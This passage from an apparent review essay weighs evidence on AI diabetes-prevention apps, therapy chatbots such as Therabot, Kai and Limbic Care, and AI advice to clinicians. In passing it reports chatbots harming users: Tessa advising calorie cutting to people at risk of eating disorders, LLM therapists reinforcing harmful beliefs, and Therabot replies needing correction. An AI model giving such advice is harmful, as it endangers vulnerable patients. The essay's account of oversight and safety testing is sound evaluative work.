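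- lowered her HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each component. Its abstract presents 12.6% and 12.4% as the combined outcome, but those figures are for the second condition alone.

| Outcome | Referred to the app | Referred to a human coach |
|---|---|---|
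| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the composite outcome | 31.7% (58 of 183) | 31.9% (59 of 185) |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and was active for 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group who began in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

Mathioudakis and colleagues decided in advance to count the app as noninferior if its success rate was no more than 15 percentage points below the coaches'. They applied this margin to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, roughly the worst result for the app that is still compatible with the data, because chance could have made the app look better in the trial than it really was. The observed difference was only 0.2 points, and the lower end of the interval was 8.2 points below the coaches, well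 within the margin.

The margin was wide. Abusamaan and colleagues calculated the sample size as if half of the participants would succeed, because that assumption requires the largest sample, though they expected a rate of 30% to 40%. With coaches succeeding 32% of the time, an app with a true rate of 17% would have been at the limit, and few services would call the two equivalent. The actual result is better than the margin required, but the app's true rate could still be about 24%, or a quarter fewer successes than with coaches.

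Similar results also don't prove that either programme worked, since no group went without one. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial, Alive-PD, in which people receiving usual care lowered their HbA1c by an average of 0.18 points in six months without structured coaching. That is almost the drop that counted as success in the Johns Hopkins trial, so some of the 27% who achieved it would probably have done so without a programme. The case that the programmes helped depends on older research, in which people who completed a human-led DPP were 58% less likely to develop diabetes.

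### More starters but no more successes

The trial compared referral to an app with referral to a human coach, rather than a year with each. Referral is often the weak point for a clinic because many patients never start. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, a report on a follow-up study, gives the typical wait before starting as 11 days for the app and 26 for the human-led programmes. The wait for a coach might have been longer if the researchers had not paused randomisation whenever no group was due to begin within 30 days.

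More people started the programme with the app than with a coach, but this did not lead to more successes. Assuming that everyone who succeeded had started their assigned programme, about 34% of starters succeeded with the app and 39% with a coach. This comparison is no longer randomised, and people who managed to join a scheduled group may have been more determined to begin with. Coaches may still do more for those who turn up, while the app compensates by reaching more people. If so, a clinic whose patients nearly all start anyway would have less to gain from the app.

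The gap in completion is harder to interpret because the criteria differed. Abusamaan and colleagues planned to count people in the human-led programmes as completers if they attended at least eight sessions in the first six months and stayed for at least nine months. App users needed eight weeks of engagement over the same period, and opening an app takes much less effort than attending a class. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) found that the median user opened the app on 98 days in 11 months, and less often as the year went on.

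It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Lalani and colleagues asked 128 users which features had helped them reach their goals. Half credited the scale and 47% the weight tracking, neither of which relies directly on AI. Only 29% credited the notifications, where the software makes the choices a coach would otherwise make, and slightly more said the notifications had not helped. People can be wrong about what influenced them, so a comparison of behaviour would be more persuasive. Ekwunife and colleagues made such a comparison in rural India, where 1,048 adults received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months, either personalised by AI or static. The personalised messages made no difference to weight or activity. The researchers did not randomise participants, but the result is a reason not to assume that the algorithm produced all of the app's benefits.

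Denise can't tell much from equal averages about which programme would suit her. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 32 would succeed with the app and 32 with a coach. If they are the same 32 people, the choice of programme doesn't affect who succeeds. If the two groups don't overlap, 64 patients could succeed, provided each got the right programme. No participant in the trial tried both, so its results fit either possibility.

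Older people used the app more, although Abusamaan and colleagues had expected younger people who were comfortable with technology to do better with it. The median age was 65 among the heaviest users and 52 among the lightest. Heavy users were also more likely to meet the composite outcome, but early success may have kept them using the app. A clinic that wanted to match patients to programmes would need to know how the app and the coaches compared within each age group.

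### Similar results, different satisfaction

A second follow-up paper by Lalani's group, in npj Digital Medicine, examined what participants thought of their programmes. According to EMJ, the human-led version scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the widest gap in overall satisfaction. The app's highest score was below the coaches' lowest. At 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app.

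The app users may have preferred a human coach partly because they knew the app's faults, such as its tiresome notifications, but had never met the coach, who might have been late or dull. The coached group could have idealised the app in the same way, but fewer of them wanted to switch.

People can benefit from a programme they don't enjoy. A connected scale shows Denise whether she is losing weight, but it doesn't give her anyone to talk to. The coached groups met live and talked with one another, while the app had no conversational element. About two-thirds of the people in each group missed the composite outcome, so most people were probably rating their experience of the year more than their results. *Exploring Components and Feasibility of Health Coaching Interventions for Self-Management* defines acceptability as a person's willingness to start and continue an intervention. The app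 did well by that standard despite its poor scores, which suggests that people will use a convenient tool they don't much like.

In *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit*, a study of a virtual coach for quitting smoking and exercising more, users gave the coach an average rating of −0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated their relationship with it lowest of all. Such dislike could matter more after the first year, when study visits have ended and people have to keep weight off on their own.

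### Coaches that can hold a conversation

An LLM might supply the conversation that Sweetch lacked. Mathioudakis (2026), in *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, confirms that the trial's app used no LLM and lists an LLM-enabled version among future plans, so the trial's results can't be carried over to a coach that talks. Trials of such coaches have so far been small and short. The coaches also have to improve on older chatbots with scripted replies, which raised activity by an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials in one review.

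In one of the few direct tests, *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) randomised 54 people to use an exercise app with an LLM coach, or the same app without it, for four weeks. The coach discussed each user's circumstances and helped write a weekly plan, which users could change by asking. Activity rose in both groups, and the proportion meeting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The LLM group was not clearly more active than the other, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference. The LLM group also spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes in attitude might help people stay active for longer, but a four-week trial cannot show this.

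A warmer coach may help people more even when they don't prefer it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three WhatsApp coaches over six weeks. All three used the same LLM and differed mainly in how much empathy they expressed. Participants struggled to tell them apart and often rated the least empathetic one as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the warmer versions, and those who started with the most empathetic one were less likely to drop out. With only 13 people, one or two unusual weeks could produce this pattern. Still, this is a second case in which what people said about a coach did not match what they did.

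Other studies compare the coaching language of LLMs and humans. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 632 people compared messages by human experts with messages from an LLM trained on a theory of behaviour change. When the messages matched their readiness to change, 68% preferred the LLM's. Shenoi and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM in motivational interviewing, a style of coaching that draws out a client's own reasons for change. In role-play, it kept to the method about as well as a novice human coach. Both results suggest that LLMs can produce competent coaching language, but neither study measured whether clients became more active over the following months.

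In a pilot trial with 36 patients, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, patients who used a chatbot were more physically active than a control group. For diabetes prevention, Ekwunife and colleagues found only two studies of conversational chatbots. Both were small feasibility studies in adolescents, with no comparison group.

### Dividing the work with a coach

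A hybrid programme could leave reminders and weekly targets to software and have a coach step in after a setback. Denise would get her step goal from the app, and a coach would call if she regained weight or stopped weighing herself.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. *Feasibility of a semiautomated, individualized coaching intervention for glycemic management* reports a six-week randomised pilot in adults with type 1 diabetes, comparing partly automated coaching with a control group. Nobody dropped out. Blood sugar control was similar in the two groups, but the coached group exchanged far more messages and became more satisfied with their treatment. The participants' diabetes was already well controlled and the pilot was short, so few of them are likely to have had a setback that would test a coach. A more informative trial would run for a year, randomise people who had fallen behind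 to either a coach's call or further automated messages, and record the coach's hours.

Payment rules can limit hybrid coaching. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, defines its version of the DPP as up to 22 sessions with a trained coach. In *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Changes*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adds coverage until the end of 2029 for online delivery that patients follow in their own time. CMS wants to compare this with live sessions, so providers may not combine the two for the same patient. A patient who struggles with the online version therefore can't have a few live sessions added to it.

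### Where coaching becomes clinical care

The Johns Hopkins trial excluded many of the people for whom automated coaching would be riskiest. Abusamaan and colleagues list eating disorders, substance abuse, major psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia, recent use of antipsychotics, unstable heart disease, and drugs that lower weight or blood sugar. Some exclusions protected participants, while others kept drug effects from being mistaken for the effects of coaching. The exclusions don't set rules for what a coach may do, but a clinic that refers such patients to an app can't cite this trial as evidence that the app will be safe for them.

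An eating disorder is especially hard for weight-loss software to detect because it can look like success. Suppose a user named Denise starts skipping meals and taking a long walk after every dinner to make up for having eaten. Her weight falls, her activity rises and she meets her goals. If the software learns from those results, it will send more of the messages that preceded them. A human coach might hear dread in how she talks about food, but could also miss it in a busy video group.

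Another risk is that language models can give dieting advice to someone who should not be dieting, as users of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa reported in 2023. Jörke and colleagues had four experts try to provoke unsafe replies from their coach, and built a set of 600 examples to test its safety filters. Such tests can catch a dangerous message, but detecting a harmful pattern that develops over six weeks of ordinary messages requires a separate check on weight, meals and exercise together.

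Medication can cause weight gain or loss that the software wrongly attributes to a client's habits. Some antipsychotics, antidepressants and steroids cause weight gain. If Denise gained four kilograms after starting one, an app might prompt her more often, when the useful decision would be whether to change the drug. A physician who reviewed the trial of Mathioudakis and colleagues for the website PREVENTION+ thought the real question was how either programme compares with GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite and blood sugar. For a client who takes one, rapid weight loss is weak evidence of her habits, and only a clinician can judge whether the loss is excessive.

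Depression can be mistaken for a lack of effort. Two weeks without a walk could mean a holiday, boredom with the app or a worsening illness, and the step count doesn't show which. A chatbot can ask, but then it needs somewhere to send the answer. Li and colleagues wrote their chatbot coaches' check-in questions partly to draw out negative feelings, so that the chatbots could respond with empathy. The chatbots also asked users to rate their stress from 0 to 5 and offered a short relief exercise at 2 or above. That seems reasonable for a bad day at work, but someone who answers 5 at three check-ins in a row needs a person to find out why.

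In each of these situations, software can safely ease off on its own authority, because a week without a weight goal does little harm. Pressing harder or resuming the goal should wait for the person who can assess the cause. A programme could divide the decisions like this:

| Sign | What the software does at once | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped meals, very fast weight loss, or exercise to make up for eating | Suspends weight and calorie goals and stops praising weight loss | A clinician who can assess eating disorders |
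| Weight change after a new drug or dose | Stops raising the goals | The prescriber |
| Persistent low mood, or high stress at several check-ins | Stops urging the client to do more and alerts the service | A licensed mental health clinician, urgently if there is any sign of self-harm |
| Chest pain, fainting or unusual breathlessness during exercise | Suspends exercise goals and tells the client to seek urgent medical help | A doctor |
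| HbA1c of 6.5% or more | Continues general support and alerts the service | A doctor, who confirms the diagnosis and discusses treatment |

A human coach needs the same list because she usually isn't licensed to make these decisions either. Unlike the software, she can telephone Denise's doctor and follow up until someone responds. Participants in the Johns Hopkins trial kept their own primary care doctors throughout, but a doctor who never sees the app's data won't know that the weight goal has been suspended. A programme without coaches therefore has to name the clinician who receives its alerts and pay for the time to answer them, which uses some of the money saved on coaching.

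## Therapeutic conversation: AI between sessions and in place of sessions

Coaching software mostly decides which goal to set and when to send a reminder. In psychotherapy, many of the important decisions are about what to say next. A chatbot that delivers therapy has to make those decisions unless people have made them in advance.

### Choosing the next reply

Suppose Denise's low mood turns out to be depression and she starts CBT. One week she says that she forgot to ring her daughter back and that she is a useless mother. Her therapist has to decide whether to explore the missed call, the quarrel behind it or the word "useless", and whether to challenge the thought yet. Asking Denise for evidence against it is a standard CBT technique, but it can sound like an argument if she doesn't feel understood. The therapist could instead use behavioural activation, helping Denise plan a call for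 Sunday without challenging the thought, on the theory that doing rewarding things lifts mood. The therapist also has to know when to stop, for example because Denise is too tired for an exercise. If Denise adds that nobody would miss her, the therapist should drop the exercise and ask about suicide.

The people who write a scripted chatbot make most of these choices before Denise types anything. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a two-week trial of Woebot, an early CBT chatbot, with 70 students. If Denise chose "guilty" from a menu, a scripted program might take her to an exercise on harsh self-judgement. But it couldn't discuss a quarrel with her daughter unless someone had written a branch for that.

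An LLM composes its replies, so it also chooses what to pursue in the conversation. Developers influence that choice through a prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, gave their chatbot a prompt that set out CBT principles and described each participant's age, occupation and problems. They set no agenda for individual sessions, so the model chose what to pursue from what the participant brought up.

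Limbic Care, an LLM-based CBT app, lets the model choose the wording but gives the company's designers more say over the technique. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht et al., 2026) describes separate software that screens each message. If the software finds signs of a crisis, it directs the user to emergency help. If the user asks about a therapeutic topic, it retrieves material that the company has already checked. In "guided sessions", it also estimates the user's state of mind and recommends a suitable exercise.

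Few studies compare scripted chatbots and LLMs directly (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*). One that does is *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a two-week trial in which 160 adults used either a rule-based or a generative version of Woebot. The two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the program. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rule-based group. If participants had to choose one version, about two-thirds of each group chose the generative one. This suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart, and that Denise may not know whether a person wrote the line she is reading.

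Trained observers notice more. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that chatbots showed a great deal of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, the chatbots wrote an average of 1,415 words and the therapists 393. A chatbot that explains at such length leaves Denise less to work out herself. Researchers at Brown University asked trained peer counsellors to hold practice sessions with LLMs told to act as therapists. Three psychologists reviewed the replies and found that the models sometimes steered the conversation too strongly or reinforced harmful beliefs, according to HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026).

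LLMs may conduct therapy better when separate software makes the clinical choices. Limbic's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a study in which clinicians rated session transcripts from 227 participants without knowing whether a human or an AI had conducted the sessions. LLMs with Limbic's software scored 43% higher on a standard CBT scale than LLMs without it, and also outscored licensed therapists. But the scale measures how well a session follows the method, not whether the patient gets better.

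### Who could change Tessa

When a clinic approves a scripted chatbot, it approves the script, so the approval means little if someone later changes how the program produces its replies. This happened to the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, in 2023. The charity had decided to close its helpline and was directing people to Tessa, a scripted chatbot on body image designed by researchers. Users then reported that Tessa had advised them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly, which can make an eating disorder worse. The charity withdrew the chatbot within days.

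After users discovered the problem, Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI feature the year before. The charity said it had not known about the change and would not have approved it. The researchers had written the original content and the charity had decided whom to offer it to, but in practice the company could change what Tessa said.

The same thing can happen less visibly when a service relies on another company's LLM. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked one group of participants to talk to the free version of ChatGPT about their troubles. When someone reached the message limit, ChatGPT switched to a smaller model, so OpenAI's usage rules, not the researchers, determined which model answered. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*,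 Eric Horvitz warns that performance can drift as models change and calls for common standards for tracking versions. A clinic could go further and require in its contract that a named clinician approve every change after running a fixed set of difficult test conversations. It should also be able to return to the previous version.

### What the Therabot trial tested

Therabot is an LLM-based chatbot from Dartmouth College, trained on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. Its first randomised trial appeared in NEJM AI in March 2025. The summary of *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people access to Therabot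 and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks and remained available without prompts for another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among users of the chatbot Therabot, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Users improved more than the waiting group in all three conditions. But the percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they compare users with their own earlier scores, and some people with depression get better within eight weeks without treatment. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements.

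Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial did not include such therapy. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials compare Therabot with an equal amount of time with a therapist.

Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls this the most rigorous human-in-the-loop oversight among the systems it covers. But Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that clinicians had to contact participants to correct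 what Therabot had told them. Staff were therefore on the loop rather than in it, because replies reached users before anyone approved them.

Those 28 interventions matter when a company cites the trial to support an app that nobody monitors. There was about one for every four users, although some users may have needed more than one. At the same rate, an app with 10,000 users would need more than 2,600 interventions in eight weeks, and its staff would have about 2.5 million user messages to read. Without those staff, some users who wrote about suicide would get only Therabot's automatic prompt to call emergency services or a crisis line. Others would follow medical advice that a clinician would have withdrawn.

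The supervision may have contributed to the benefits too. Participants whom clinicians contacted about suicidal thoughts received some human care, and the trial can't separate the effect of that care from the chatbot's. When asked whether the results validated the apps already on sale, Jacobson replied, "Quite the opposite." Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

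### Trials with harder comparisons

Beating a waiting list is a low bar. In the American Academy's report, Robert Levenson says that trials with waiting-list controls almost always find that something is better than nothing, and he asks for comparisons with other active treatments. Four trials published in 2026 did this. Huang and colleagues compared an LLM with trained student counsellors, McFadyen and colleagues compared Limbic Care with a digital CBT workbook, and Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. The largest of the four, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, compared Kai, a conversational AI platform, with group therapy.

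| Trial | Compared with | Participants | Length | Main result | Funding or company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot | Waiting list | 210 adults | 4 weeks, plus 4 without prompts | Symptoms fell more than on the waiting list | Dartmouth College funded the work |
| Shoshani and colleagues: Kai | Group therapy; waiting list | 995 students in distress | 12 weeks, with follow-up 3 months later | Anxiety lower than in both other groups; depression lower than on the waiting list | Lead author is Kai.ai's chief psychologist |
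| Huang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 chatbot | Student counsellors; no treatment | 90 young adults with anxiety | 4 weeks | Neither clearly better than no treatment | University and hospital researchers |
| McFadyen and colleagues: Limbic Care | Digital CBT workbook | 540 adults with anxiety or depressive symptoms | 6 weeks | More use of the app, similar symptoms | Limbic developed the app and ran the trial |
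| Kuta and colleagues: ChatMind | ChatGPT; questionnaires only | 147 adults | 3 weeks | Depression fell with both chatbots; no clear difference between them | Recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company |

More than half of the Kai chatbot's apparent advantage over therapists came from anxiety rising in the therapy group. At the end of treatment, the Kai group scored about two points lower than the therapy group on a 21-point anxiety scale, after adjusting for starting scores. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with slightly fewer students, gives the scores behind this difference. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai and rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both of the other groups.

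Group therapy did no better than the waiting list for anxiety, so it was a weak comparison. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that each group met for 90 minutes a week, with about 20 students to one psychologist. The trial ran in Israel during a period of war, between April and October 2025, when an app that answers at any hour may have had a particular advantage over a weekly meeting. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, includes a second experiment against individual therapy, which would be a better test. It would be more convincing still if people without a stake in Kai ran it. Shoshani is the chief psychologist at Kai.ai (ConsultantLive, 2026).

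Huang and colleagues told everyone in both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI, so that expectations would not affect the comparison. One group was actually typing to psychology or psychiatry students. Anxiety fell by 3.6 points in the student-counsellor group and 1.9 in the AI group. The AI group stopped improving after two weeks, and its members found the chatbot formulaic and sometimes felt that its questions led nowhere. With 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to show that either treatment was better than no treatment, and it used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Still, the student counsellors, who were undergraduates with three months' training and a professional supervisor, seem to have done at least as well as the model.

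When treatment is more structured, it may matter less whether a therapist or an AI replies. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), people with social anxiety took an internet CBT course and received feedback from either a therapist or an AI. They improved almost as much with the AI, though participants had expected more from a therapist. Such courses set the lessons and exercises in advance, so the AI has fewer clinical decisions to make than a chatbot does in open conversation.

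The Limbic Care results are a reason not to rely on ratings of session quality. McFadyen and colleagues found that people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than those of workbook users. People who chose the guided sessions had a larger drop in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

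ChatMind had a therapeutic method built in but did no better than ChatGPT. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either.

Reviews report similar results for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies of depression and finds an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, which by convention is small to moderate. It finds almost no effect on anxiety across eight studies. Kai's clearest benefit was for anxiety, so that benefit needs to be replicated.

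### Practice, support and replacement

These trials test chatbots in different roles. A chatbot can help a clinician's patient practise between sessions, support someone with mild symptoms on its own, or replace the therapist of someone with a diagnosed illness.

When a chatbot supports practice between sessions, the therapist keeps authority over the treatment. Denise's therapist could ask her to plan phone calls this week and leave questioning her thoughts until later, and the chatbot would help with that one task. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot that added a chatbot to therapist-led group CBT. The therapists could read the exchanges, and the software flagged any mention of self-harm, though no conversation triggered an alert. This is the easiest role to supervise, but none of the trials in the table tested it. A trial to test it would give every patient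 the same therapist and the same hours, and only half of them the chatbot. McFadyen and colleagues note that doing homework between sessions predicts better results in CBT, so an app that people open more often could help even if it adds little by itself.

The therapist also has to find time to look at the conversations. Horvitz describes chatbots that flag excerpts or write summaries for her. This saves time, but the software determines which parts of Denise's week the therapist sees.

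Stand-alone support for mild symptoms has the most evidence. The average student in the Kai trial was in the mild range for both anxiety and depression, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. On this evidence, a chatbot can modestly reduce symptoms over a few weeks or months. A specialised app has not yet proved better than a workbook or a general chatbot, so a clinic would have to justify the app's cost on other grounds, such as better crisis detection. Although Kai was used as stand-alone support, it had licensed clinicians to review conversations that its software flagged as risky and a support team on duty around the clock, according to Reichman University's news release on EurekAlert!. The trial did not test what a clinic would get if it bought the chatbot without these staff.

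The evidence is weakest for using AI to replace a therapist for someone with a diagnosed illness. The Therabot trial comes closest to testing this, since Dartmouth describes its participants as people with diagnosed disorders, but there was no therapist for Therabot to replace, and staff were ready to step in. Huang and colleagues excluded people with a history of diagnosed mental illness. The Kai researchers say that AI is no substitute for human treatment, particularly in complex conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, for which Kai did no better than the waiting list.

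Severe illness brings further difficulties. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes Terabot, a different system from Therabot. Terabot had trouble processing long or unclear answers, and errors during exercises forced restarts. Some patients ignored it or shouted. Human facilitators were present during the sessions and recorded these problems, but a patient whose therapist had been replaced by software would not have that therapist there. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's lead author, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. None of the 2026 trials tested a chatbot without human backup in severely ill people, so they provide no evidence against his view.

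### Whether to offer chatbots more widely

The first argument for wider use is that few people get treatment, so for many the alternative to a chatbot is no immediate help. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waits average more than three months. Chatbots are also available at night, when therapists usually are not, and Therabot's users turned to it more in the middle of the night.

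Critics reply that the people with the greatest need are mostly missing from the evidence. Limbic Care's trial excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves, and Kai's excluded those with suicidal thoughts. The access argument therefore works best for people with mild symptoms, who could also use a workbook, which costs little and has no risk of improvised bad advice. Supporters can answer that people use the app more than a workbook, but in McFadyen's trial the extra use did not make them feel better.

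Short trials are another weakness. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of research on students, treatment lasted from about seven days to 16 weeks, but depression often returns months or years later. Levenson points out that the benefits of many conventional treatments also fade, so it would be unfair to demand permanent results only from software. That is a good reason to hold both to the same standard, with follow-up of at least a year and a record of who needed further treatment.

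There is less evidence on harm than on benefit. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but only 104 of their participants used a chatbot. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of no cases in a group that size. In a service with 10,000 users, the same rate would mean 300 people seriously harmed. The studies in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* report no human monitoring during treatment, apart from Therabot's and a few others. Researchers who don't read the conversations can miss a harmful reply unless the user complains.

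Supporters reasonably reply that waiting also does harm and that hardly anyone measures it. Some people on a waiting list get worse, and some turn to general chatbots that no clinic has assessed. A fair trial would count suicide attempts, hospital admissions and worsening symptoms in the same way for people who get the chatbot and people who wait.

Until such trials exist, a service can reduce the risk by treating the chatbot as a stopgap while Denise waits for a therapist. She would keep her place in the queue, and a clinician would review her case if her scores rose or she stopped replying. If the service instead counted the chatbot as her treatment and closed the referral, the chatbot would replace therapy she had not yet started.

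## AI advice to clinicians and coaches, and its effect on their judgement

When Denise reaches the front of the queue, a therapist takes over her treatment, but software may still assist. It can draft a reply to a message she sent overnight, rank antidepressants for her doctor or write up the session. These are human-in-the-loop arrangements, so how well they protect Denise depends on whether the professional can tell good advice from bad. Bad advice can also lead the professional into a mistake they would not have made alone.

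### What the professional sees

| Kind of advice | What she sees | When | What it takes to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reply | A complete message to the patient | Before she has written anything | Rewriting or deleting the draft |
| Suggested edit | Sentences to add to her own message or swap into it | While she is writing | Ignoring the suggestion |
| Treatment recommendation | One treatment or a ranked list, sometimes with reasons | During the consultation | Choosing something else, and perhaps explaining why |
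| Session feedback | Scores or comments on how she ran the session | After the patient has left | Nothing if the feedback is private, or an argument with her employer if it isn't |
| Notes | A summary of what the patient said | After the session | Checking the summary against her memory or a transcript, then correcting it |

Agreeing with an AI's suggestion usually takes less work than disagreeing. When an AI drafts a reply, the professional can send it with one click or spend several minutes writing her own. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of LLMs in health care communication, calls this practice "LLM draft-physician review". *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports that raters often found LLM replies clearer and more empathetic than those of physicians.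 But the studies it pools covered short written exchanges and had no data on patient safety or health outcomes. A clear, warm draft might still be wrong for the client, for example by encouraging her to ring her daughter when she and her therapist had agreed to wait a week.

Mistakes in notes are harder to catch, because the therapist has to notice what is missing. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, Kacie Kelly cites a task force's finding that AI scribes, which write notes from a recorded conversation, reduced clinicians' mental load and burnout. It was unclear whether they also allowed clinicians to see more patients. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Suppose Denise says her family would be better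 off without her, and the summary records this as "reports family stress". The therapist who heard the remark may remember it, but a colleague covering for her next month will see only the summary.

### Suggested edits for peer supporters

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with suggested edits, involving 300 peer supporters recruited from the platform TalkLife. Peer supporters reply to people in distress online, usually without training. For the experiment, all 300 received brief training in empathy and then wrote replies to ten real posts.

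One group wrote without help. The other could ask HAILEY, an AI system, to suggest new sentences or replacements for existing ones. For example, it might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter could accept the change with a click, rewrite it or ignore it.

On an automated empathy scale from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 in the group with HAILEY and 1.48 in the group without it, a difference of about 20%. Other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies and preferred the HAILEY group's 47% of the time and the other group's 37%. The difference in empathy scores was larger, about 39%, among supporters who said they found such replies difficult to write. With HAILEY, they did almost as well as the supporters who reported no difficulty. But Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty only at the end, when using HAILEY could already have affected the answers.

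The supporters used the suggestions selectively. Among those whose habits the researchers could classify, 22% never asked for help, and fewer than 3% always asked for it and always used it.

The experiment measured the empathy in the text of the replies, which nobody in distress received. It also excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, where a bad suggestion could do the most damage. HAILEY's edits can also change more than the tone. One sample insertion, "Have you tried talking to your boss?", proposes a course of action. A similar tool for health coaches could insert a question about whether Denise still needs her tablets, and a coach who clicked to accept it would be exceeding the coaching role.

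Session feedback works more slowly because it can only affect later sessions. A convincing trial would randomise therapists to receive feedback or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. A rise in the software's own scores would be weaker evidence that feedback helps patients, particularly if an employer used those scores to set pay, which would give therapists a reason to talk in whatever way the software rated highly.

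### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

Mistakes are easier to count in drug choices than in replies to someone in distress, because such a reply can be good in many ways. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had already rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

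Each clinician made 17 choices, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model. In fact the researchers had written the recommendations and made one in three of them wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Some recommendations came with an explanation, which took one of three forms:

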